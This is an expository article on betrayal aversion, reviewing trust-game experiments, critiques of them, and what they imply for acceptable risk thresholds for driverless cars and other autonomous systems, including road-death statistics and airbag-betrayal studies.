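# Betrayal aversion and acceptable risk thresholds for autonomous systems

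## Trust, chance and the harm a machine can do

Betrayal aversion is the tendency to dislike, avoid or punish a harm more when a trusted party causes it than when chance causes the same harm with the same probability. Suppose one trip carries a one in ten million chance that a falling tree will crush the car and kill the driver, and another carries the same chance that a driverless taxi will turn into the path of a lorry and the collision will kill the passenger. A traveller who cares only about staying alive has no reason to prefer either trip. Yet the death in the taxi may well seem worse, and some people would accept a slightly higher risk from the tree to avoid the risk from the taxi.

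One possible reason is that the passenger had put her life in someone's hands. A company built the car, invited her into it and told her it was safe. Nobody had promised anything about the tree. (It has to be a tree that nobody was neglecting. If the landowner had known for a year that the trunk was rotten, the first case is about trust as well.)

Under standard decision theory, a rational and self-interested person facing the same payoffs and odds should choose the same way whoever or whatever settles the outcome. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, sum up this position as "a risk is a risk is a risk", but argue that people also bear a betrayal cost, an added loss from being betrayed, beyond the material loss. They give the example of a political leader who would rather run a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate.

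A tolerance ratio measures that preference. It is the highest probability of harm a person accepts from one source divided by the highest they accept from another. For this leader, the ratio for harm from a subordinate relative to harm from an accident is below 0.8. The number is only an illustration, because the students in the experiments behind it played for small sums of money, and nobody has shown that such a ratio carries over to a risk of death.

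### Avoiding, feeling and punishing

Researchers look for betrayal aversion in three places, and the results need not agree.

Most laboratory studies measure whether people avoid a risk before anything has gone wrong. Experimenters keep the stakes fixed, change the source of the risk, and record who accepts it or at what odds. They usually use the trust game, in which one player either takes a sure payoff or lets a second player choose between sharing fairly and keeping more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) found in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* that first players demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when a chance device did.

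Felt betrayal is an emotion, and researchers mostly study it by asking people about it. *In AI We Trust* (2020) distinguishes it from disappointment with the example of an office lift that is out of order. The person who relied on the lift is let down, but would not normally call it a betrayal. People can anticipate a bad feeling and avoid what might cause it. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser (2011) found that players were generally willing to risk their money on a stranger, but many were unwilling to risk learning that the stranger had chosen to betray them. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that subjects tended to choose safety options that protected them less overall in order to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself would hurt them. This tendency weakened when the researchers dampened the emotion, for instance with pleasant imagery.

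Bohnet and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Koehler and Gershoff in which people felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and set heavier hypothetical penalties for them. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) treat avoiding betrayal beforehand and punishing it afterwards as two signs of the same dislike of seeing a norm of trust violated. That is a reasonable starting point, but punishment is harder to interpret than avoidance because it also serves other purposes. A fine can make a car company more careful and pay for a funeral, but fining a tree would do neither. Even a person with no betrayal aversion would therefore want to punish the company and not the tree, so a gap in punishment between the two deaths is weak evidence of betrayal aversion. A person's avoidance and punishment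 can also differ in strength. Someone who takes a driverless taxi home every night may want ruinous damages after a fatal crash, while someone who would never get into one may be quite forgiving.

Public argument about driverless cars is mostly about this last stage, and it tends to start with an incident and turn quickly to who should answer for it. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, describes a typical case. One night in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped at the dead junctions with their hazard lights blinking. No car crashed and nobody was hurt, but local news covered it, a city supervisor called for a hearing, and some safety experts called it a warning. Slotkin notes that the same day's deaths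 in ordinary crashes did not make the news. Novelty explains part of the difference, but the episode does show that a machine's failure can draw attention even when it harms no one. Laboratory results about the odds people accept beforehand are weak evidence of what they will demand at a hearing.

### What betrayal aversion is not

Several other dislikes could make the taxi seem worse than the tree, and most of them are better established than betrayal aversion.

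Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain outcomes whatever their source, so it should make a person avoid both trips equally. Aimone and colleagues measured risk aversion and betrayal aversion in the same 56 students and found no relation between them, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest one.

Ambiguity aversion means preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. Estimates of deaths from falling trees are based on decades of records, whereas a new machine has a short history. A passenger who suspects that "one in ten million" is the company's guess has a reason to hesitate other than betrayal aversion.

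Inequality aversion is a dislike of ending up with less than somebody else. A person who breaks trust usually profits from it, whereas a tree that injures someone gains nothing. Experimenters can therefore mistake resentment of the other party's gain for resentment of the betrayal, unless they give both players the same payoffs in the chance version of the game as in the trust version.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, and it is strongest in people who have just seen the algorithm make a mistake. Betrayal aversion is a greater reluctance to risk harm from a trusted party, which may be a human, than from chance.

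People also accept less risk when they dread it, did not choose it or cannot control it. The taxi passenger cannot steer, which makes the taxi's risk less acceptable, but the driver under the tree had no control over the tree either. Bohnet and colleagues concede that "arguments could be made either way" about whether trusting another person feels less controllable than facing nature.

A nervous passenger in a driverless taxi might have all of these motives at once, so the two deaths alone cannot demonstrate betrayal aversion. Demonstrating it requires an experiment that holds the other motives constant.

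### Autonomous systems and the limits set for them

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by running software, sending messages or spending money on their own. Most such systems still have some human involvement. The taxis in San Francisco were treating dead traffic signals as four-way stops, as their designers intended, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote team before moving. They stalled because the requests came in faster than the team could clear them. They were still autonomous systems, because no one was approving the thousands of other actions they took that night.

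An acceptable risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may use a system. A legislature, a regulator or the developer may set it. This rule is distinct from the risk that any particular person would accept, though public attitudes can raise or lower the threshold.

The most complete risk thresholds combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, but some thresholds include no numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of leading AI developers, gave one policy 0% on this point. The policy set its thresholds at model capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" and gave no probability for those risks. Without a probability, nobody can say whether such a limit is stricter than the one for cars.

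### Units of risk

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). That is 1.10 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles, though the same risk looks quite different in other units.

| Unit | US road deaths in 2025 | Assumption |
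|---|---|---|
| Per 100 million vehicle miles | 1.10 | none |
| Per ten-mile trip | about 1 in 9 million | average risk on every mile |
| Per hour of driving | about 1 in 3 million | average speed of 30 mph |
| Per resident per year | about 1 in 9,300 | 340 million residents |

A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 0.000000011 per mile. The risk is ten times that over ten miles, or 1.1 in ten million, and thirty times that over an hour at 30 mph. The yearly figure is 36,640 deaths divided by the population. The one in ten million assumed for the two deaths at the start is therefore close to the whole risk of a fatal crash on an ordinary short drive. The official count includes pedestrians and everyone else who dies in a traffic crash, so this is not quite the risk to the person in the seat.

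Whether a system meets a risk threshold can depend on the unit used to measure risk. If two cars are equally dangerous per mile, but one drives through a city at 15 mph and the other on a motorway at 60 mph, the motorway car is four times as dangerous per hour. A limit on risk per hour could therefore ban the motorway car and allow the city car. Annual risk also depends on how much a car is used. At the same risk per mile, a taxi that covers 60,000 miles a year has five times the annual risk of a private car that covers 12,000.

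The human baseline also varies, which makes "as safe as the average driver" a looser standard than it sounds. Slotkin's essay puts ordinary road deaths at about 115 a day, which fits the tolls of 2022 and 2023, but the 2025 total works out at about 100. The rate also changes with the season. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, but winter rates are often low. In 2014 the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last. Counts also differ between organizations. The quarterly figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* add up to 17,175 deaths for the first half of that year, while the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 18,846, about a tenth more.

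Deaths are also too rare per mile to be a good measure of a young fleet's safety. Waymo, the company whose taxis stalled in San Francisco, had logged over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human driving would produce about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing none, so the death count is weak evidence so far. Waymo's headline comparison uses a more common event, crashes that cause serious injury or worse, and the company reports 95% fewer of these than human drivers. This large difference applies to the places where the cars run. Analysts have pointed out that they travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

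### Which comparison a study makes

Of the two deaths at the start, one was caused by a machine and the other by nature. The main lines of research make different comparisons. Economists who study betrayal aversion compare a trusted person with chance, and researchers who study driverless cars compare a machine with a human driver. A result from one comparison does not settle the other.

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust computers more than humans. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which players trusted 63% of the time when a computer settled the outcome at random and 49% of the time when a human partner did (men accounted for the difference). In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), players trusted a human partner 73% of the time and an AI partner 62%. The computer in the first experiment ran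 a lottery, so there was no one to betray the players, whereas the AI in the second made the decision. It is fair to summarize either result as showing that people trust computers more, or less, than humans, but the summary is not very informative without the set-up.

If people prefer chance to a person, and a person to an AI, they may also prefer chance to an AI. The two experiments don't establish this, because they used different subjects and different games, and nobody in either faced a physical risk.

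Participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) reported more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI driver than towards a human one in imagined crash dilemmas. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), the wider literature is mixed on whether people judge machines more harshly. Even a firm answer would not show whether people are angrier at a machine than they would be at a falling tree, or whether their anger has anything to do with trust. People also demand more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. In its summary of earlier work, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) attributes this demand to algorithm aversion, outrage at harm that machines cause and a preference for having a human in charge. A person could hold all of these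 attitudes towards a machine she had never trusted.

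## Trusting a person compared with taking a bet

The trust game reduces trust to one decision about a stranger. This makes it a poor model of a taxi ride, but it lets an experimenter replace the stranger with a draw from an urn and keep nearly everything else the same. Most of the dispute over betrayal aversion is about what else changes when the stranger is replaced.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser recruited 145 students around Boston and had each play one of three games. In all three, the first player chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly.

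In the trust game, the first player chose between a sure $10 for each player and a gamble whose outcome the second player decided. The second player could split the money evenly, which gave them $15 each, or keep $22 and leave the first player $8. The risky dictator game had the same payoffs for both players, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome and the second player made no choice. The solo lottery used the same urn and the same $10, $15 and $8, but paid no one else.

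The trust game and the risky dictator game differ in whether a person or chance decides the outcome, so comparing them should reveal any betrayal aversion. The solo lottery checks for inequality aversion, since a first player who resents someone else getting $22 should like the risky dictator game less than the solo lottery.

### Asking for a threshold

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players for a minimum acceptable probability (MAP), the lowest chance of the $15 outcome at which they would give up the sure $10. A higher MAP means more reluctance to take the risk.

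Each game also had a true probability, which the first players did not know when they answered. In the trust game, it was the share of second players in the room who had chosen the even split. In the other two games, the experimenters wrote it down and taped it to the blackboard in a sealed envelope. Once everyone had named a MAP, the experimenters announced the true probability. Anyone whose MAP was no higher than it played the gamble, and everyone else received $10.

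Under these rules, a player does best by answering truthfully, because her answer cannot improve the odds and a false one can only lead her to the wrong option. Suppose she would gamble at any chance above 40%. If she writes 60% and the actual chance is 50%, she gets $10 when she would have preferred the gamble. If she writes 20% and the actual chance is 30%, she has to play a gamble she dislikes. The second players did not know that anyone was naming thresholds, so they had no reason to pose as trustworthy.

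Nine of the 31 second players (29%) chose the even split, so the experimenters filled the urn with 100 marbles, 29 of them white. That is almost exactly the break-even chance, since a gamble between $15 and $8 is worth $10 on average when the chance of $15 is two in seven (28.6%).

| Game | What settles the gamble | First players | Mean MAP | Median MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | second player | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
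| Risky dictator game | urn | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Solo lottery | urn, no second player | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

People betting on a person wanted much better odds than people betting on the urn, who wanted roughly fair ones. A difference of 22 points would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. To keep a sure $10, the average first player turned down gambles worth up to $11.78 in the trust game and up to $10.24 in the risky dictator game. The two urn games did not differ significantly, so envy of the other player's $22 had little net effect, though some first players may have been glad to see a stranger do well, which would offset any envy.

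### From thresholds to a betrayal cost

Bohnet and colleagues converted the gap into a betrayal cost algebraically. If the $15 outcome has a utility of 1, and the $8 outcome has a utility of 0 when chance produces it, then the sure $10 has some utility s between 0 and 1. In the risky dictator game, a player is indifferent when the chance p of the good outcome satisfies p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = s, so her MAP is s.

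In the trust game the bad outcome also means that someone has betrayed her, which lowers its utility from 0 to −b, where b is the betrayal cost. She is now indifferent when p − (1 − p)b = s. Solving for p gives

MAP = (s + b) / (1 + b)

If b is zero, this equals s. The American means are 0.32 for s and 0.54 for the trust-game MAP, which gives b = 0.22 / 0.46, or about 0.48. So betrayal itself reduced utility by nearly half the difference between the worst and best outcomes. Utility is roughly proportional to money for such small sums, so being betrayed was about as bad as losing another $3.35.

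The thresholds also give a tolerance ratio, which is the highest chance of the bad outcome that players accepted from the urn divided by the highest they accepted from a person. These were 68% and 46%, so the ratio is about 1.5. In the formula, the tolerated chance is 1 − s for the urn and (1 − s) / (1 + b) for a person, so the ratio is exactly 1 + b. A cautious player and a bold one with the same b therefore have the same ratio.

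However, b is measured relative to the stakes. If betrayal by a stranger causes a fixed amount of misery, equivalent to losing $3.35, then in a game with $7,000 between the good and bad outcomes, b would be about 0.0005 and the ratio would be barely above 1. If the misery grows in proportion to the stakes, the ratio stays at 1.5. Games played for a few dollars can't show which is right.

People also varied a good deal around this single number. The most common answer in the trust game was 0.75, which implies a betrayal cost of about 1.7 for a player with an s of 0.32. The number is also a net figure, because some people may enjoy having their trust rewarded, which would lower their MAPs. The gap measures the betrayal cost minus any such pleasure.

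### Six countries

Bohnet and colleagues ran the same three games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, scaling the payoffs to local student wages. Including the original American data, there were 833 subjects, of whom 494 were first players who named a threshold. The last column below is calculated as before.

| Country | MAP, trust game | MAP, risky dictator game | Gap in points | Tolerance ratio, chance to person |
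|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 8 | 1.2 |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 16 | 1.3 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 22 | 1.5 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 15 | 1.3 |

The average gap was 15 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. It was positive in every country but not statistically significant in Brazil or China. Those two results don't show that Brazilians and Chinese do not mind betrayal, because China had only 21 first players in each of the two games and neither country differed significantly from the United States. Only Oman stood out from the sample as a whole.

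The American row reports the original experiment again, so it doesn't count as a replication. The average gap in the five new countries is about 13 points, which replicates the original effect but is noticeably smaller.

Women named higher thresholds than men for both the urn and people, and the gap between the two games was almost identical (14 points for women and 15 for men). The American sample alone showed the same pattern. So women in these experiments were more cautious than men about gambling in general, but no more averse to betrayal. Status may matter more than gender. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) cites two studies in which members of high-status groups, or people whose path had differed from their peers', seemed more betrayal averse.

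### What else could raise the threshold

Bohnet and Zeckhauser listed several alternatives to their explanation. People may dislike handing control to someone else. They may find it tiresome to judge a stranger's character or unpleasant to put him in an awkward position. They may also not want to owe their $15 to his kindness. Any of these would raise the trust-game MAP even if people did not mind betrayal itself.

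One reply to the idea that people avoid trusting others because they want to stay in control is that employers in wage experiments will pay to punish workers who accept a generous wage and then shirk. Anger at betrayal explains this punishment better than a wish for control, which doesn't explain it at all. But the reply is weaker than it looks, because it uses how people react after a betrayal to explain why they avoid the risk of one.

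Confusion might also explain the gap, since people are not used to stating a MAP. According to Polipciuc, at most 40% of first players in a 2016 study by Quercia got a short set of comprehension questions right at the first attempt. Quercia repeated the trust-game comparison with a simpler method, in which players chose between the sure payoff and the gamble for each of a list of odds. The instructions gave the odds as frequencies ("so many out of so many"), and the explanations were clearer. Players understood this version better, and the results were much the same. Confusion probably adds noise to MAPs but does not seem to create the gap.

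Loss aversion is harder to dismiss. People weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and what they count as a loss depends on what they expected. A player who expects most strangers to behave decently may see 40% odds in the trust game as a loss and demand better ones. She has no such expectation of an urn whose contents she doesn't know, so her MAP would then be higher for the trust game than for the urn.

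### The ambiguity critique

In the original design, the first player does not know the true probability in either game, and her hunches about it may well differ between the two. Bohnet and colleagues saw this but argued that it should not matter, because a MAP is a cut-off. For each possible probability, the player only has to decide whether she would gamble at those odds, and that decision does not depend on how likely she thinks that probability is.

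Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, replied that this describes an ideal player, who treats every possible value as a separate problem, as expected utility theory requires. Many experiments have found that people do not reason this way, and ambiguity aversion itself is a departure from the theory. A real player may look at the choice as a whole and ask how likely she is to end up with $15, $10 or $8 if she writes down a given number, and her answer depends on her hunch.

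Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the player has no betrayal cost at all. Her sure $10 has a utility of 0.245, so under the standard theory she should write 0.25 in both games. In the trust game she suspects that 29% of people are trustworthy. She thinks this hunch is as likely to be right as not, and if it is wrong she considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. Her threshold then has these consequences:

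| She writes | Chance of $15 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $8 | Value to an expected-utility player | Value to a strongly ambiguity-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 12% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.73 | 12% | 86% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The ambiguity-averse player in the last column squares her probability of getting each outcome or better. Squaring barely lowers a near certainty (a 98% chance of getting $10 or more becomes 96%), but it cuts a 50% chance to 25%. She therefore prefers the high threshold, which almost guarantees her at least $10. In the risky dictator game, the same player has no hunch and treats every percentage as equally likely. She therefore expects better odds from the urn than from people, and her best threshold is only 0.39. Betrayal does not contribute to this 34-point gap between the games.

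So ambiguity can produce the whole effect, but the example doesn't prove that it does. The squaring is a strong assumption. When Li and colleagues used a milder distortion, typical of how people treat known probabilities, the thresholds were 0.40 and 0.31. That gap of 9 points is smaller than the 15 in the six-country data and well below the American 22. The hunches are also invented, and a more optimistic view of strangers would give different thresholds. Still, the example shows that nobody can infer a betrayal cost directly from a gap in MAPs. The b of 0.48 is correct only if the players were expected-utility maximizers, and many of them surely weren't.

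Li and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student faced one of three unknowns: which letter was on a hidden card, which of three snacks a stranger would pick, or which of three ways a partner in a trust game would divide the money. The researchers offered bets that paid €15 for a correct guess, and found what known chance of winning €15 the student considered just as good. Students who dislike an unknown will accept poor known odds to avoid betting on it.

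The index was 0.07 for the cards, 0.01 for the snacks and −0.05 for the trust-game partners, where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean dislike. Only the score for the cards differed reliably from zero. Students were, if anything, happier to bet on a partner who might betray them than on a card, and they treated the partner much like the person choosing a snack. Li and colleagues concluded that there was no betrayal aversion after controlling for ambiguity, although they said they were not making strong empirical claims.

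A defender of betrayal aversion might object that this experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the bets had little to do with being hurt. A student could win €15 by correctly betting that her partner would be selfish. Any pain she felt at his selfishness would be the same whether she chose that bet or the known odds, so it would cancel out of the comparison. The method measures dislike of uncertainty about a possible betrayer, and someone who doesn't mind that uncertainty can still hate being betrayed.

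The result is also hard to reconcile with the worked example. If people dislike an unknown card more than an unknown partner, ambiguity aversion should have made Bohnet and Zeckhauser's sealed envelope less attractive than the trust game. Ambiguity could explain the original gap only through different hunches, or through a second effect that Li and colleagues found. Students distinguished less sharply between likely and unlikely events when a partner's trustworthiness was at issue. People who respond this way will prefer the partner when the chance of a good outcome is low and the card when it is high.

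### Telling people the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, removed ambiguity by telling students at Cornell the odds. First players had $5, which they could keep or hand to a second player. If they handed it over, the experimenters raised it to $20, and the second player either returned $10 or kept everything. Forty first players learned that 80% of the second players in their group had returned $10, and another 35 learned that the figure was 46%. Both figures were true, because the experimenters had collected the second players' decisions beforehand and sorted them into groups. The first players also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn with the same chance of winning $10.

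In the lottery, 77.5% of people with an 80% chance of winning took the bet, compared with 28.6% of those with a 46% chance. The odds made much less difference in the trust game. At 46%, people were significantly more willing to trust a person than to bet on the urn, which is the opposite of betrayal aversion. At 80%, willingness did not differ between the two.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning call this "principled trustfulness". Refusing to hand over the money implies that a particular person is a cheat, and people are reluctant to imply that even when they privately believe it. In earlier studies by the same researchers, about 70% of first players trusted the second player, although on average they expected fewer than half of the second players to return the money. The same people wanted about a 62% chance of winning before they would bet on a lottery. On this view, a MAP lets players protect themselves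 without snubbing anyone because they set terms in the abstract, whereas in a yes-or-no decision they can protect themselves only by snubbing the other player.

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the second player received $10 if the first player declined to gamble, but in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game he received nothing. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's lottery also had no second player, so generosity gave people a reason to gamble in the trust game but not in the lottery. Their result therefore combines the effects of politeness and generosity with any betrayal aversion, and it cannot show that betrayal aversion was zero.

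Other comparisons give similar results, though several have the same weakness. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports two laboratory studies with 841 participants, more than in the six countries combined. The studies varied the payoffs and matched the perceived chances of winning across the trust game and the lottery, both on average and in their spread. Neither study found any sign of betrayal aversion, and people again risked their money more readily on a person than on the lottery. Polipciuc also describes a 2014 experiment by Breuer and Hüwe in which the same people sent equal amounts in a trust game and in a bet with the same odds, but the bet, like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's lottery, involved no second player.

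Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) compared investing in a person with investing in a computer that decided at random. Li and colleagues report that the study found no difference in behaviour. But the review *Trust Games and Beyond* reports that people's attitudes to risk explained their decisions with the computer but not their decisions with a person. So people do not seem to treat trust as just another bet, even when they invest similar amounts. Something other than risk affects their decisions to trust, and it need not be fear of betrayal.

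### Keeping the betrayal and hiding it

Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, controlled for both ambiguity and loss aversion. They kept human partners, real betrayals and the same chance of betrayal in every version of the game, and varied only whether the first player could find out that her own partner had betrayed her. In one version, she could lose money without ever learning what he had chosen. Her expectations of strangers apply equally to both versions, so any difference must come from the prospect of knowing. The possibility of finding out reduced investment by about a third.

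This is the best evidence that betrayal itself matters. It fits the same researchers' finding that 46.2% of investors, when given the choice, chose not to learn whether they had been betrayed. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, 66.3% of second players kept the money, but first players who trusted still made $6.38 on average, compared with a safe $5 if they didn't. A first player who refused to trust because she feared finding out about a betrayal therefore gave up about $1.38 on average.

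The design isolates one part of betrayal aversion, people's dread of knowing who betrayed them. It does not detect the aversion of people who would mind a betrayal just as much without knowing who was responsible. It also does not reproduce the original comparison with an urn, so the drop of a third cannot be converted into a tolerance ratio.

### The same person in both games

Almost all of these experiments compare groups, but Aimone and colleagues measured betrayal aversion in 56 individuals by having each play both the trust game and the chance version. All the participants knew that real players' choices set the odds in both, so their expectations should have been the same and loss aversion should not have caused a difference between their two answers.

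The average MAP was 53.5% with a person and 49.4% with chance. The gap was only 4.1 points because larger differences in opposite directions partly offset each other. On average, the 44.6% of participants who wanted better odds from a person wanted them to be 24 points higher, and the 32.1% who wanted better odds from chance wanted them to be nearly 21 points higher. The remaining 23.2% gave the same MAP for both.

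Those percentages correspond to 25 betrayal-averse people and 18 "betrayal seeking" ones. Tossing a coin 43 times would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If answers to MAP questions are as noisy as the comprehension tests suggest, many people in both groups may simply have answered carelessly. But noise doesn't explain all the differences between people. In follow-up sessions run by Aimone and colleagues, 71 participants completed the task once with gains and once with losses, and a person's betrayal aversion in one version clearly predicted it in the other. Some people do seem consistently warier of a person than of chance, and others consistently less wary.

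The defenders have two reasons to think 4.1 points is too low. The participants had already played repeated trust games, and Aimone and colleagues suspect that this experience had reduced their dread of betrayal. People who answer the same question twice may also stay close to their first answer. Bohnet and colleagues had seen this in their pilot studies, so they gave each person only one game.

### An effect that faded

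Polipciuc's study avoids the second problem. She gave each first player either the trust game or the chance version, and told those in the chance version that the computer would draw from real second players' decisions. The payoffs were similar to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's and came as lottery tickets for €100 vouchers. She ran the experiment twice, seven months apart, with first-year business and economics students from the same cohort, to test whether people are more averse to betrayal by outsiders than by members of their own student group. The students were not more averse to betrayal by outsiders in either wave.

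In the first wave, the average MAP was 61.2 with a person and 52.7 with chance, a gap of 8.5 points that was borderline statistically significant. In the second wave, the averages were 57.8 and 61.5, a gap in the opposite direction that was not significant. Most of the change came from the chance version, where students demanded more of the computer than before, while their demands of each other hardly changed.

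Polipciuc suggests that students in the second wave thought more analytically because they had more time, or that the less analytical students had failed their exams and left. The first explanation is doubtful because, although the time limit rose from 20 minutes to 40, the median student finished faster, in 10.7 minutes rather than 13.6. Comprehension may matter more. In the first wave, Polipciuc could use only 65 of 173 first players because the rest had misunderstood the rules. With everyone included, the gap was not significant. In the second wave, her team corrected misunderstandings in person and kept everyone.

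Perhaps the gap did not fade. Each wave had a margin of error of at least ten points either way, so a true gap of, say, three or four points in both waves would be compatible with what she found.

### Intentions, and a new preprint

If people demand extra odds because they dislike betrayal, they should stop demanding them when the other player cannot mean any harm. Polipciuc reports two tests of this. Butler and Miller (2018) found that the premium vanished or turned negative when first players knew that their partners did not know the consequences of their own choices. In a 2022 working paper, Polipciuc and Strobel found the usual premium in a trust game but none in a game where both players wanted the same outcome.

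These results support the defenders. A partner who does not know what he is doing is still a person whose choice nobody can predict, so ambiguity alone would not obviously make him more acceptable. A determined critic could still say that people expect better odds from someone choosing blindly than from someone with a reason to cheat, and on Li and colleagues' account these expectations affect MAPs. The Polipciuc and Strobel paper is also not fully independent evidence, because it includes the data from Polipciuc's first wave.

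The newest study, a 2026 preprint titled *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, supports betrayal aversion. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had 49 students make 200 decisions about a lottery and 200 about cooperating with a series of anonymous partners. Before each decision, a chart showed the odds, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Success doubled a small stake, while failure lost half of it, which went to the partner in the cooperation task. The students accepted fewer gambles on partners than on the lottery, even though the odds and their own payoffs were the same. Of the mathematical models the researchers fitted to the choices, the best included a penalty for betrayal in addition to the one for losing money.

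The students' ratings of their feelings may be more informative. They felt worse when a partner betrayed them (3.12 on a nine-point happiness scale) than when they lost the lottery (3.83), but better when a partner was loyal (8.29) than when they won the lottery (7.76). If both feelings influence the decision about equally, a real dislike of betrayal could have little effect on the average choice. Li and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their own null result.

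Displaying the odds removes most of the ambiguity, so the preprint offers real support for betrayal aversion despite the failed replications. But the lottery paid nobody else, so resentment of the partner's gain could explain some of the difference. The researchers also used random numbers for the partners' odds and presented them as past behaviour, and six students doubted that the partners were real. The journal eLife has posted the preprint with its reviewers' comments, and the researchers have not yet revised it.

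### How much is left

The experiments that used MAPs are the easiest to put on one scale.

| Experiment | MAP, person | MAP, chance | Tolerance ratio, chance to person | Players in the chance game knew that real players' choices set the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser, United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.5 | no |
| Bohnet and colleagues, five other countries | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.3 | no |
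| Polipciuc, first wave | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.2 | yes |
| Aimone and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.1 | yes |
| Polipciuc, second wave | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.9 | yes |

The ratio is smaller wherever the players knew that the odds came from the same source. This is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in other ways and the later ones are small, but it is what one would expect if different guesses about the odds had inflated the early results. For an average student dealing with an anonymous stranger, a tolerance ratio between 1 and 1.2 seems more likely than 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Polipciuc cites unpublished work by Engelmann and others which found that betrayal aversion separately affected trust only when people were extremely confident in their partners, more confident than people usually are.

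Some people can feel strongly about betrayal even when the average aversion is near zero. The individual measure and the investors who preferred not to know both suggest that a large minority, perhaps two in five, will give something up to avoid a betrayal. A smaller group seems to prefer a risk that depends on a person. The reluctance to trust is most visible when people set their terms in advance, when they will find out what the other person did, and when that person had something to gain by cheating them. It is least visible, and can reverse, when they must accept or reject a particular person.

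These games may understate the effect. The second player was a stranger who had promised nothing, and the first player often expected him to keep the money, so being let down by him was a fairly weak form of betrayal. A company that sells an airbag has invited far more trust.

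## When a protective product causes the harm

Aimone and colleagues trace research on betrayal aversion to a 2003 paper in which Koehler and Gershoff tested how people react when someone or something meant to prevent a harm causes it instead. When a product causes the harm, this is called safety-product betrayal. The standard example is an airbag that opens so violently that it kills a driver who would otherwise have survived the crash. An airbag that doesn't open fails to protect the driver, but it doesn't cause the harm.

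### Officers and orchestra conductors

In the part of the 2003 paper about people, participants rated treason as a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did, presumably because the officer had a duty to protect the country. Participants also wanted harsher punishment for a crime when the offender's job was to guard against it, as when a day care worker abuses a child.

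When people judge the same crime by different offenders, the stated harm is the same, but they may assume differences that the description leaves out. An officer knows more secrets than a conductor, so his treason sounds more damaging even if it is described identically. A day care worker is alone with children for much of the day and parents cannot watch him, which is a good reason to want a stronger deterrent. Courts in many countries also treat abuse of a position of trust as an aggravating factor, so some participants may have been repeating a rule they already knew. The results show that people think a duty to protect matters, but they are weaker evidence that people dislike betrayal for its own sake. Choices between products avoid most of these problems because they don't involve deterring anyone.

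### One airbag death against a hundred others

Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. In a serious crash, people in the first car had a 2% risk of dying. People in the second car had a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill them. For every 10,000 people in serious crashes, that is 200 deaths with the first car and 101 with the second.

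Most people said they would pick the first car, according to a column in Newsday. When another version attributed the extra 0.01% to factors other than the airbag, most people chose the second car, so they could follow the arithmetic.

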